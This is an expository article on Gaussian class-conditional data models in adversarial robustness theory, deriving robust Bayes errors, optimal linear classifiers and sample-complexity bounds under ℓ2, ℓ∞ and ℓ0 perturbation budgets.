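# Gaussian class-conditional data models in the theory of adversarial robustness

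## What is a Gaussian class-conditional model, and why use it to study robustness?

A Gaussian class-conditional model describes labelled data in which each class of inputs follows its own Gaussian (normal) distribution. Statisticians have long studied classification in this model under the name discriminant analysis. Since about 2018, theorists have also used it to study adversarial robustness, which is how well a classifier withstands small changes to its inputs that are chosen to cause errors. In this model, they can calculate the lowest error any classifier can reach under such changes, and how many training examples a learner needs to come close to it. They can't do the same for photographs, because nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from.

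An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier err. In images, the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. The summer-school lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) give a typical size for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs: changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255 is enough to destroy the predictions of an ordinarily trained network. They also repeat an early explanation of why such small changes suffice. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum w·x of the d coordinates of the input x and decides by its sign. An attacker who shifts each coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the sum reduces it by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) in total. If the weights have roughly constant size, this total grows in proportion to d. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel and move the sum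 by an amount of order ε√d.

### The model, the adversary and the two kinds of error

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, set out the version of the model that much later work follows. One first draws a label y, which is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each, and then draws the input x from N(yμ, σ²I). Put another way,

x = yμ + σg,

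where μ is a fixed vector of d numbers and g is a vector of d independent standard normal draws. The data form two round clouds, centred at +μ and −μ. The covariance σ²I makes the noise isotropic: it has the same size σ in every direction. A more general form of the model replaces σ²I with an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ, which both classes share, so that the clouds become ellipsoids of the same shape and orientation.

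The adversary sees an input and its label and adds a perturbation δ to the input, subject to a budget ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Most papers use either the ℓ2 norm, which is Euclidean length, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any coordinate. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the adversary change every coordinate by ε at once, which produces a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√d. When the dimension d is large, the same ε therefore describes a far stronger adversary in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2.

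For a classifier f, the standard error is the probability that f(x) ≠ y. The robust error is the probability that some δ within the budget gives f(x + δ) ≠ y. Since δ = 0 is within the budget, the robust error is never smaller than the standard error. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a robust error of 1/2, because no perturbation can change its output and it is right about one of the two classes.

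The definition keeps the true label fixed when the input is perturbed, even if the perturbed input lands deep in the other class's cloud. Other papers measure how often the adversary can change the classifier's output from what it was on the clean input. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that bounds on that quantity are not comparable with bounds on the robust error.

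Both errors are defined on the true distribution, which the learner does not know. The learner must estimate μ from n labelled examples, for instance by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ, each of which equals μ plus noise. The sample complexity of a task is the number of examples a learner needs to bring the error below a stated level, and it depends on which error is used. Schmidt and colleagues describe a regime in which one example is enough for a standard error of 1%, while robustness to a constant ℓ∞ budget requires a number of examples that grows roughly as √d.

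### The robust error of a linear classifier

A linear classifier through the origin outputs the sign of w·x for some weight vector w. Its robust error has an exact formula, and most of the theory starts from it.

The formula uses the dual norm ‖w‖\*, which is the largest value that w·δ can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1, where ‖δ‖ is the norm used to measure perturbations. It is the most that a perturbation of size one can change the score of a linear classifier with weights w. If perturbations are measured in ℓ2, the maximizing δ points along w, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂. If they are measured in ℓ∞, the maximizing δ shifts each coordinate by one unit, with the same sign as the matching weight. The dual norm is then ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d|, the same sum that appears in the early explanation of adversarial examples.

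Now take an example (x, y). The classifier labels it correctly when y(w·x) > 0. It labels it correctly under every allowed perturbation when the smallest value of y w·(x + δ) is still positive. By the definition of the dual norm, the adversary can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖\*, so the condition becomes

y(w·x) > ε‖w‖\*.

Multiplying x = yμ + σg by y gives yx = μ + σyg, and yg has the same distribution as g because the normal distribution is symmetric. Hence y(w·x) is a single normal random variable with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The robust error is the probability that this variable falls at or below ε‖w‖\*. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

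robust error = Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖\*) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Setting ε = 0 recovers the standard error. Rescaling w changes nothing, so only its direction matters. Once ε‖w‖\* exceeds w·μ, the classifier does worse than one that always gives the same answer.

With d = 2, μ = (3, 1), σ = 1 and ε = 1, we can compare the weights w = (3, 1), which point along the class mean, with w = (1, 0), which ignore the second coordinate. For w = (3, 1), w·μ = 10, ‖w‖₂ = √10 ≈ 3.16 and ‖w‖₁ = 4. The standard error is Φ(−10/3.16) = Φ(−3.16), the ℓ2 robust error is Φ(−(10 − 3.16)/3.16) = Φ(−2.16), and the ℓ∞ robust error is Φ(−(10 − 4)/3.16) = Φ(−1.90). For w = (1, 0), both dual norms equal 1, and the three errors are Φ(−3), Φ(−2) and Φ(−2).

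| Weights | Standard error | Robust error, ℓ2 | Robust error, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.08% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| (1, 0) | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Weights along the mean perform best on clean inputs and against the ℓ2 adversary, but not against the ℓ∞ adversary. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 can cancel the second coordinate's signal, which has size 1, and any weight on that coordinate then only adds noise. For example, the weights (3, 1) give the point x = (0.8, 1.2) with label +1 a score of 3 × 0.8 + 1.2 = 3.6, so the classifier gets it right. The ℓ2 adversary can lower the score by at most 3.16, which is too little to change the prediction, but the ℓ∞ adversary can move the point to (−0.2, 0.2), where the score is −0.4 and the classifier gets it wrong.

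### Why robust classification is not decided point by point

The formula covers only linear classifiers. Finding the best performance any classifier could achieve requires searching over all possible classifiers, and this robust problem is fundamentally different from the ordinary one.

The standard error is the chance of misclassifying each input, averaged over inputs. A classifier's prediction at one point doesn't affect its error at another, so the best rule, the Bayes classifier, picks the most probable class at each x separately. But the robust error at x depends on the classifier's predictions throughout the ball of radius ε around x, so changing the prediction at one point can change the error at every point from which an adversary can reach it.

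*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) gives a minimal example of a Bayes classifier that is not robust. Half the probability is on a point x₁ with label +1 and half is on a point x₂ with label −1, and the two points are at most ε apart. The Bayes classifier labels both points correctly, so its standard error is 0. Its robust error is 1, because the adversary can move either point onto the other. A constant classifier has a robust error of 1/2, which is the lowest possible.

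*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) gives a Gaussian example with three classes on a line, with means −μ, 0 and +μ, unit variance, and proportions 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The middle class is the most probable at x = 0, so the Bayes classifier assigns it an interval around zero. Yet a rule that never predicts the middle class can have a lower robust error. With μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the Bayes interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.35, which is narrow enough for the adversary to push every middle-class input out of it. The adversary can also push some outer-class inputs into it. The Bayes classifier's robust error is about 61%, against 52% for the rule that splits the line at zero between the two outer classes.

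Because the decisions interact, finding the best rule can be computationally hard even when the distribution is fully known. Shaeiri and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for many problems that computer scientists believe have none. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a k-vertex graph such that any two are at least three edges apart, which was already known to be NP-hard. They turn each vertex into a point in a space with k(k−1)/2 coordinates, placed so that two points lie within ε of each other exactly when an edge joins their vertices. Each point has probability 1/k and its own class. To be robustly right about point i, a classifier must assign class i to that point and all its neighbours. It can do this for two points at once only if they are not adjacent and share no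 neighbour, which means they are at least three edges apart. The points that the best classifier gets robustly right therefore correspond to a largest set of vertices at least three edges apart.

One step in this argument holds only if the adversary must move a data point onto another data point, but the definition of robust error allows any position within the ball. In the construction, points not joined by an edge are still close enough that their balls of radius ε intersect, so an adversary could move either point to the midpoint between them. Halving the budget to ε/2 fixes this. Two balls then intersect exactly when an edge joins their vertices, and the best classifier gives the largest set of vertices with no edges among them, which is also NP-hard to find. Dai and colleagues describe optimal classification in the same terms. They join two examples of different classes by an edge when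 the adversary can make them look identical, and the examples a classifier gets robustly right form a set with no edges among them.

The hardness depends on having many classes. With two classes and a finite list of examples, every edge joins an example from one class to an example from the other, and Dai and colleagues note that efficient methods find the best classifier for such graphs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) reduces this case to pairing up as many confusable examples as possible, and *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) computes the optimal attack by the same kind of matching. A classifier that answers at random can also be more robust than a deterministic one. If three equally likely examples from three classes are confusable in pairs but not all three at once, a deterministic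 rule is robustly right about only one of them, while a rule that tosses a coin between the two candidates is right half the time on each.

So the NP-hardness theorem alone is not a reason to use the two-class Gaussian model. But the finite methods only give a number for a particular list of examples, not a formula for how that number depends on d, σ or ε.

### What the Gaussian assumption buys

In the two-class Gaussian model, finding the most robust classifier reduces to finding the best direction for a linear one. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that when the classes are equally frequent and share a covariance, some linear classifier has the lowest robust error of any classifier, for every perturbation budget whose shape is convex and symmetric about the origin, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. In their proof, the adversary shifts all inputs of one class by the same vector and all inputs of the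 other class by its opposite. The shifted classes are still Gaussians with a common covariance, so a linear rule separates them as well as any rule can. The shared covariance need not be isotropic, and *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) extends the result under an ℓ∞ budget to unequal class frequencies by adding a constant offset to the linear score. The covariance does need to be shared, because the best boundary between Gaussians with different covariances is generally curved even without an adversary.

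The error also has a closed form when the noise is not isotropic. For a general covariance Σ, the score y(w·x) is still normal, and √(wᵀΣw) replaces σ‖w‖₂ in the formula. Isotropy does simplify the choice of w. With isotropic noise and an ℓ2 budget smaller than ‖μ‖₂, the best direction is μ itself. For other combinations of noise and budget, *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) obtains the direction and the robust Bayes error (the lowest robust error of any classifier) from a convex optimisation problem.

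Isotropy also means that rotating the axes leaves the shape of the class distributions unchanged, so Cagnetta and colleagues can place the whole class mean on the first coordinate when they work out the standard error. This step also works for an ℓ2 budget, but not for an ℓ∞ budget, because rotating a cube changes which perturbations it contains. An example from Dan and colleagues shows how much a rotation can change the robust error under an ℓ∞ budget. Suppose Σ is the identity and the budget is 6/√d. If the mean is (6, 0, …, 0), the linear formula with w = μ gives a robust error of Φ(−(6 − 6/√d)), which approaches about one in a billion as d grows. If the mean is rotated so that every coordinate equals 6/√d, the standard error stays the same, but the adversary can shift both class means to the origin, and no classifier has a robust error below 1/2.

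Another reason to use the Gaussian model is that its isoperimetric inequality is known, though this reason depends more than the others on the noise being isotropic, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. An isoperimetric theorem identifies which regions of a given probability gain the least probability when a border of fixed width is added. For isotropic Gaussian noise, these are half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. If a region has probability Φ(a), then the region together with everything within Euclidean distance ε of it has probability at least Φ(a + ε/σ), and half-spaces attain this minimum. For inputs of class +1, the robust error is the probability of the region that the classifier labels −1 together with a border of width ε around it. Dobriban and colleagues apply the theorem to each class, then use the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing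 to show that the two half-spaces can share one flat boundary. This gives a second proof that linear rules are optimal, which also covers unequal class frequencies. The proof requires the noise and the set of allowed perturbations to have the same shape. With a general covariance Σ, rescaling the axes can make the noise isotropic, but it also turns the Euclidean ball of perturbations into an ellipsoid, and the inequality no longer gives the exact answer.

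The model is useful for studying learning because a Gaussian prior on μ gives a Gaussian posterior. Suppose that before seeing any data, each coordinate of μ has a standard normal distribution, as Schmidt and colleagues assume in their lower bound. After n examples with noise σ²I, the distribution of μ given the data is again normal. Its mean is n/(n + σ²) times the average of the yᵢxᵢ, and each coordinate has variance σ²/(n + σ²). To the learner, a new input of class +1 is then also normal, with the same mean and variance σ² + σ²/(n + σ²) in each coordinate. One can therefore write down exactly what remains uncertain after seeing the data and study how an adversary could exploit it, whatever algorithm the learner runs. Any known covariance would preserve this property, but isotropy makes the arithmetic identical in every coordinate.

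The last reason is that a result about such a simple model can extend to richer ones. Schmidt and colleagues regard the simplicity as a strength because their main theorem is a lower bound on the number of examples any learning algorithm needs. If a richer family of distributions contains the Gaussian model, or can simulate it, then an algorithm that learned every member of the family from fewer examples would also learn the Gaussian one, which the theorem rules out. The argument does not depend on isotropy, so a bound for isotropic Gaussians is also a worst-case bound for the wider class of models with arbitrary covariance. But the bound need not hold for a family that merely resembles the Gaussian model. In a second model that Schmidt and colleagues study, every input coordinate is either +1 or −1, and a classifier that rounds each coordinate to the nearer value removes any ℓ∞ perturbation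 smaller than 1, so the Gaussian bound does not apply.

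## What is the lowest robust error any classifier can reach?

When the two classes are equally frequent and the distribution is fully known, the robust Bayes error depends only on how close the adversary can bring the two class means, measured in units of the noise. The adversary does this by shifting every input in a class by the same vector. Against the best classifier, tailoring the perturbation to each input does not raise the error any further.

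### Euclidean attacks on isotropic noise

With isotropic noise and an ℓ2 budget ε, the robust Bayes error is

Φ( −(‖μ‖₂ − ε) / σ ) if ε < ‖μ‖₂, and 1/2 otherwise.

To prove the formula for ε < ‖μ‖₂, we need to show that some classifier reaches this error and that none does better. The linear classifier with weights w = μ reaches it. Here w·μ = ‖μ‖₂² and ‖w‖\* = ‖μ‖₂, so the formula for the robust error of a linear classifier gives Φ(−(‖μ‖₂² − ε‖μ‖₂)/(σ‖μ‖₂)), which simplifies to the expression above.

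For the lower bound, let z = εμ/‖μ‖₂, the vector of length ε in the direction of μ. The adversary subtracts z from every input labelled +1 and adds z to every input labelled −1, which moves the two classes towards each other. This attack is within the perturbation limit, so a classifier's robust error is at least its error on the attacked data. Attacked inputs with label y have the distribution N(y(μ − z), σ²I), so they follow another Gaussian class-conditional model, whose mean μ − z has length ‖μ‖₂ − ε.

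Finding the lowest error on the attacked data is an ordinary classification problem, which we can solve point by point. At a point x, the log ratio of the two class densities is 2(μ − z)·x/σ², so the best rule predicts the sign of (μ − z)·x. Its error is Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂/σ) = Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ), and no classifier can have a lower error on the attacked data.

If ε ≥ ‖μ‖₂, the adversary can choose z = μ. Inputs from both classes then follow N(0, σ²I) and carry no information about their labels, so no classifier has a robust error below 1/2, which a constant classifier achieves.

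With ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and σ = 1, for example, the lowest possible error is 0.13% without an adversary, 2.3% for ε = 1, 16% for ε = 2 and 50% for ε = 3. Shaeiri and colleagues also derive this formula and point out that robustness becomes impossible once ε reaches half the distance between the class means. Their proof assumes that the best classifier has a continuous decision boundary. The shift argument works without this assumption because it applies to any classifier.

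The attack in this proof depends on μ but not on the classifier, so the lowest achievable error is the same whether the adversary chooses its perturbations before or after seeing the classifier.

### Any norm and any covariance

The argument extends to other norms and covariances if we measure distances in noise units. For a vector v, define

‖v‖_Σ⁻¹ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

If the coordinates have independent noise with standard deviations σ₁, …, σ_d, this is √(v₁²/σ₁² + … + v_d²/σ_d²), so each coordinate counts in multiples of its own standard deviation. The adversary now chooses the z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε that makes ‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹ as small as possible. Bhagoji and colleagues prove, and Dan and colleagues restate in this form, that

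robust Bayes error = Φ( −‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹ ),

and that the linear classifier with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) attains it.

The lower bound follows from the same argument as before. If the adversary shifts the two classes by z in opposite directions, they become Gaussians with means ±(μ − z) and covariance Σ, and no classifier can tell them apart with error below Φ(−‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹).

For the upper bound, we have to show that an adversary who knows the weights w can do no better than the shift z. The set of allowed perturbations is convex, so it contains the line segment from z to any other allowed perturbation z′. Since z is the closest allowed point to μ, moving from z towards z′ cannot reduce the distance to μ. The derivative of ½‖μ − z‖²_Σ⁻¹ in the direction z′ − z is −w·(z′ − z), and it therefore cannot be negative, so w·z′ ≤ w·z. The shift z thus lowers the score by as much as any allowed perturbation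 can, so ε‖w‖\* = w·z.

The numerator in the linear formula is then w·μ − ε‖w‖\* = w·(μ − z) = ‖μ − z‖²_Σ⁻¹. The denominator is √(wᵀΣw) = ‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹. Their ratio is ‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹, so the classifier's robust error equals the lower bound.

If an ellipsoid with the shape of the noise grows around μ, it first touches the set of allowed perturbations around the origin at z. The best decision boundary is parallel to the ellipsoid's tangent plane at z.

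If the set of allowed perturbations has the same shape as the noise, the point of contact always lies on the line from the origin to μ, and one classifier is optimal for every budget ε. Otherwise the best direction usually changes with ε, so protection against attacks reduces accuracy on clean inputs somewhat. Dobriban and colleagues find that this loss grows when one class is more frequent than the other.

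### Which coordinates survive an ℓ∞ attack

For an ℓ∞ budget and isotropic noise, the adversary minimises (μ₁ − z₁)² + … + (μ_d − z_d)² subject to |zᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. Each term involves a different coordinate, and the budget limits each coordinate separately, so the adversary can solve the problem one coordinate at a time. If |μᵢ| ≤ ε, it sets zᵢ = μᵢ and removes that coordinate's signal completely. If |μᵢ| > ε, it moves the coordinate's mean towards zero by ε. The mean that remains has coordinates

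μᵢ − zᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. The optimal weights are proportional to the soft-thresholded mean, and the robust Bayes error is Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂/σ).

For the earlier example with μ = (3, 1), σ = 1 and ε = 1, the thresholded mean is (2, 0), so the weights (1, 0) achieve the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach, 2.3%. If the mean is (3, 2) instead, the thresholded mean is (2, 1). The second coordinate then gets half the weight of the first, rather than the two thirds that would be optimal without an adversary.

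Bhagoji and colleagues use this solution to explain how a feature can be useful but not robust. A coordinate whose mean is smaller than ε helps to classify clean inputs, but an adversary can erase its signal. They attribute this to the mismatch between the ℓ∞ budget, which treats each coordinate separately, and the noise, whose natural measure is Euclidean length. They also note that each further increase in ε does less damage, because fewer coordinates have signal left to remove. If m coordinates still have signal and their means are equal, raising ε by a small amount t shortens the remaining mean vector by t√m.

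When the coordinates have independent noise of different sizes, the adversary's choice of z stays the same, and the optimal weights become (μᵢ − zᵢ)/σᵢ². For a given budget, whether a coordinate gets a nonzero weight therefore depends only on its mean. A coordinate with a mean of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.01 identifies the class almost perfectly on clean inputs but is useless against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5.

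### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

The usual measure of how hard it is to separate two Gaussian classes is the signal-to-noise ratio 2‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹, the distance between the class means in noise units. The best standard error is Φ of minus half this ratio. Dan and colleagues define the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio as the same distance after the adversary has moved the means as close together as it can:

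adversarial signal-to-noise ratio = 2‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹.

The robust Bayes error is Φ(−r/2), where r is this ratio, so two problems with the same ratio have the same lowest robust error, even if their dimensions, covariances or types of attack differ.

The ordinary ratio does not determine the lowest robust error, as the earlier example shows. With unit noise and an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d, the two means of length 6 both have an ordinary ratio of 12. After soft-thresholding, the adversarial ratio is 0 for the mean spread over all d coordinates and 12 − 12/√d for the mean that lies in a single coordinate.

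The same calculation covers the cases in between. Suppose the mean has length 6 and is spread evenly over m of the d coordinates, so each of those m equals 6/√m. The attack reduces each to 6/√m − 6/√d, which leaves a mean of length 6(1 − √(m/d)). For d = 10,000, the budget is 0.06 and the results are as follows.

| Coordinates that share the mean | Size of each | Adversarial signal-to-noise ratio | Robust Bayes error |
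|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11.88 | 1.4 in a billion |
| 100 | 0.6 | 10.8 | 33 in a billion |
| 2,500 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.13% |
| 6,400 | 0.075 | 2.4 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0 | 50% |

All five models have the same Bayes error on clean inputs and the same robust Bayes error against an ℓ2 adversary. Against the ℓ∞ adversary, the robust Bayes error depends on how concentrated the signal is, but it is still far below 1% when the signal is spread over a quarter of the coordinates.

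### ℓ2 attacks when the noise differs between directions

With an ℓ2 budget and a general covariance, z is the solution of a minimisation problem with one constraint, on the length of z. At the minimum, the weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) must point in the same direction as z, so z = τw for some number τ ≥ 0. Multiplying w = Σ⁻¹(μ − τw) by Σ and collecting terms gives

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ.

The adversary uses its whole budget, so τ must satisfy τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε. The left side rises steadily from 0 towards ‖μ‖₂ as τ grows, so there is exactly one solution whenever ε < ‖μ‖₂. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives a full proof and uses the resulting error as the target that trained networks have to match.

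If the coordinates have independent noise with variances λ₁, …, λ_d, the optimal weight on coordinate i is μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ). Without an adversary, τ is 0, and a coordinate with very little noise gets a very large weight. An adversary can exploit that weight with a small perturbation. Adding τ to every variance limits the weight such a coordinate can get. As ε approaches ‖μ‖₂, τ grows without bound, the differences in noise stop mattering, and the weights become proportional to μ.

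Kumano also writes the same weights as the solution of a regularised problem, which minimises half the variance of the score y(w·x), minus the score's mean, plus (τ/2)‖w‖₂². The last term penalises long weight vectors, which an ℓ2 adversary can exploit most. It follows from the same formula that the optimal robust rule is the one that would be chosen without an adversary if the data contained extra isotropic noise of variance τ.

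For example, suppose one coordinate has mean 2 and variance 1, and the other has mean 0.5 and variance 0.01. On clean inputs the second coordinate separates the classes better, since its mean is five standard deviations from zero, compared with two for the first. The best weights without an adversary are (2, 50). With a budget of about 0.70, the equation for τ gives 1/3, and the best robust weights are about (1.5, 1.46). The adversary removes a quarter of the first coordinate's mean and 97% of the second's. The robust Bayes error is 6.6%, whereas the weights (2, 50) have a robust error of 86%, which is worse than always giving the same answer.

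### How pairing the classes bounds every classifier

The shift argument starts from a good guess about the attack, but Bhagoji and colleagues derive the same bound from optimal transport, the theory of how best to match one distribution to another. Their theorem gives the lowest robust error for any pair of equally frequent classes, Gaussian or not.

The theorem is based on a coupling, which matches inputs of class +1 with inputs of class −1 so that the pairs use up all the probability in both classes. A pair is confusable if the adversary can turn both members into the same input. A classifier must give that shared input a single label, so it can be robustly correct on at most one member of the pair. If a share p of the pairs are confusable, the classifier's robust errors on the two classes add up to at least p. When the classes are equally frequent, its overall robust error is at least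 p/2.

Every coupling gives such a bound, and the best bound comes from the coupling that makes confusable pairs most likely. Finding this coupling is an optimal transport problem in which the cost is 0 for a confusable pair and 1 for any other pair. If C is the lowest average cost of any coupling, every classifier has a robust error of at least (1 − C)/2.

For example, suppose class +1 consists of the points 1, 2 and 5 on a line, class −1 consists of the points 3, 6 and 9, and all six are equally likely. With a budget of 0.5, two points are confusable if they are at most 1 apart. Pairing 2 with 3, 5 with 6, and 1 with 9 gives two confusable pairs out of three, so by the bound, any classifier has a robust error of at least 1/3. The rule that predicts +1 below 4 and −1 above it gets only 3 and 5 wrong, even under attack, so its robust error is exactly 1/3.

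Bhagoji and colleagues prove that this agreement is general. Under mild technical conditions on the adversary, some classifier attains (1 − C)/2. Their proof uses Kantorovich duality, which pairs the problem of finding the minimum-cost coupling with the problem of assigning numbers to the points to certify that no coupling has a lower cost. Because every cost is 0 or 1, these numbers can also be 0 or 1. They then mark which inputs a classifier gets robustly right, and one can construct the best classifier from them.

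For Gaussian classes, Bhagoji and colleagues use a coupling they call "translate and pair in place". As in the shift argument, it subtracts z from the inputs of class +1 and adds z to the inputs of class −1. Where the two shifted densities overlap, it pairs inputs that land on the same point. An input x of class +1 is paired with x − 2z, and the adversary can move both to x − z. The overlap contains a share 2Φ(−‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹) of each class, so every classifier has a robust error of at least half that share. This is the same bound as in the shift argument, and the linear classifier with weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z) attains it.

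In one dimension with μ = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 1, the shifted means are +1 and −1, and the overlap is 2Φ(−1), or about 32%. In this share of cases, the coupling pairs an input of class +1 with an input of class −1 exactly 2 units to its left, so every classifier has a robust error of at least about 16%.

The transport bound also holds for any restricted family of classifiers, such as neural networks of a given size, although the lowest robust error within the family may be higher than the bound. Bhagoji and colleagues also evaluate the bound on image datasets, and Dohmatob uses transport to derive further bounds from the geometry of high-dimensional class distributions.

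### Attacks on a limited number of coordinates

The formula Φ(−‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹) relies on the set of allowed perturbations being convex. An ℓ0 attack with budget k can replace up to k coordinates with any values. Such sparse attacks can describe changes to a few words in a text or to a few features of a malicious program. Their set of allowed perturbations is not convex. For k = 1, it contains a change to the first coordinate and a change to the second, but not their average, which changes both.

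Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, in *Robust Classification under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, study the same two-class Gaussian model under these attacks. No linear classifier is useful here, even for k = 1, because an adversary can pick one coordinate with a non-zero weight and give it a large enough positive or negative value to decide the sign of the score. The paper gives the robust error of a linear classifier as 1/2, but under the definition of robust error it is 1 whenever any weight is non-zero, because the adversary can force the wrong answer on every input.

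#### The truncation classifier

Delgosha and colleagues instead propose a classifier that limits the influence of extreme values. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, sorts the products, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and takes the sign of the sum of the rest. Suppose k = 1, all weights are 1, and an input of class +1 is (1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.8, 0.5). If an adversary replaces 1.2 with −100, the ordinary sum falls from 2.6 to −98.6. The classifier discards −100 and 0.8, and the remaining sum is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.6, so it still predicts the right class.

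Before truncating, the classifier also filters out some coordinates altogether. To describe which ones, let νᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ be the mean of coordinate i in noise units, and suppose that the noise is independent across coordinates. Delgosha and colleagues scale the problem so that ν has Euclidean length 1, which fixes the best standard error at Φ(−1), or 16%. If F is the set of coordinates that the classifier keeps, they prove that its robust error is at most

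1/√(2 log d) + Φ( −‖ν_F‖₂ + 16k√(2 log d) · ‖ν_F‖∞ / ‖ν_F‖₂ ),

where ν_F contains the entries of ν for the coordinates in F, and ‖ν_F‖∞ is the largest of them in absolute value. Dropping a coordinate reduces the signal ‖ν_F‖₂, but dropping the strongest ones also reduces the penalty for truncation, which is proportional to ‖ν_F‖∞.

In one example, the first coordinate of the mean is d^(−1/3) and the others are all close to d^(−1/2). When d is one million, these values are 0.01 and about 0.001, so the first coordinate contributes only one ten-thousandth of the squared signal but makes the largest entry ten times as big. Dropping this coordinate extends the theorem's guarantee from budgets somewhat below d^(1/3) to budgets somewhat below √d.

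#### An attack that erases coordinates

To show that no classifier can do much better, Delgosha and colleagues construct a randomised attack on a chosen set A of coordinates. For each coordinate in A, the adversary compares how probable the observed value is under the two classes. If it is at least as probable under the wrong class, the adversary leaves it alone. Otherwise, the adversary keeps the value with probability equal to the density under the wrong class divided by the density under the true class. If it does not keep the value, it replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. (The paper's description interchanges the probabilities of keeping and replacing, but its formula for the resulting density matches this version.)

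The values that the adversary keeps are distributed according to the overlap of the two class densities, the same overlap that the Gaussian coupling matches without moving. This overlap and the distribution of the random replacements are the same for both labels, so the attacked coordinates carry no information about the class. A classifier can use only the coordinates outside A, so its error is at least Φ(−‖ν_Aᶜ‖₂), where ν_Aᶜ contains the entries of ν outside A.

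This attack replaces few coordinates when each one carries little signal, because the two densities then overlap almost completely. The adversary replaces coordinate i with probability 2Φ(|νᵢ|) − 1, which is at most 0.8|νᵢ|, so the expected number of replacements is at most 0.8 times the sum of |νᵢ| over A. Delgosha and colleagues allow a budget of log d times that sum. If the attack would exceed this budget, the adversary leaves the whole input unchanged, which lowers their bound on the error by at most 1/log d.

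#### The attack size at which robustness collapses

The two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors in the budget. Roughly, an adversary with budget k can erase coordinates, strongest first, until their |νᵢ| add up to k. If the erased coordinates contain a fraction c² of the squared signal, the lowest robust error is about Φ(−√(1 − c²)).

When the signal is spread evenly, every νᵢ equals 1/√d and their sum is √d. If k is much smaller than √(d/log d), the truncation classifier's error is close to 16% for large d, about what it would be with no adversary. Once k reaches √d log d, no classifier does appreciably better than guessing. Robustness is therefore lost when the adversary can change about √d coordinates, a fraction of the input that shrinks to zero as d grows.

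For d = 10,000, each coordinate's mean is 0.01 noise units, and the adversary replaces each coordinate with probability 0.8%. It changes about 80 coordinates on average, which is enough to remove all information about the label. The guarantee for the classifier is informative only in far larger dimensions. At d = 10,000, its upper bound on the error is already above 1/2 for k = 1, although the classifier may perform better.

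The lowest robust error can also rise gradually with the adversary's budget. Delgosha and colleagues consider a mean whose coordinates form blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more coordinates, each block holding an equal share of the squared signal. A larger budget lets the adversary erase more blocks, starting with the smallest, whose coordinates are strongest. With a budget of d^α for α up to 1/2, it erases a fraction 2α of the squared signal, and the lowest robust error approaches Φ(−√(1 − 2α)) as d grows. (The paper omits the square root in this example, but its general theorem implies it.) The error is 16% near α = 0, 24% at α = 1/4 and 50% at α = 1/2.

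These matching bounds require independent noise. For correlated coordinates, Delgosha and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that can be far apart, and they leave the exact answer open.

When ν has length 1, the sum of the |νᵢ| is at most √d, and it equals √d only when the signal is spread evenly across the coordinates. An even spread is therefore the worst case against an ℓ∞ adversary, but it is the best protection against an ℓ0 adversary. If the whole signal sits in one coordinate, an ℓ∞ adversary with a small budget can barely weaken it, but an ℓ0 adversary can erase it with a single change. The optimal classifier against an ℓ∞ adversary accordingly uses soft-thresholding to discard the weakest coordinates, while the truncation classifier, which is optimal against an ℓ0 adversary, filters out the strongest.

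## When must a classifier give up accuracy to gain robustness?

Accuracy and robustness conflict when the classifier with the lowest standard error is not the one with the lowest robust error. Even a learner who knows the data distribution exactly must then choose between the two classifiers. In the Gaussian model, whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the class frequencies, the shape of the noise and the norm used to measure perturbations.

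Accuracy and robustness do not conflict when the two classes are equally frequent, the noise is isotropic, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget. The weights w = μ minimize standard error and, for any budget below ‖μ‖₂, also minimize robust error.
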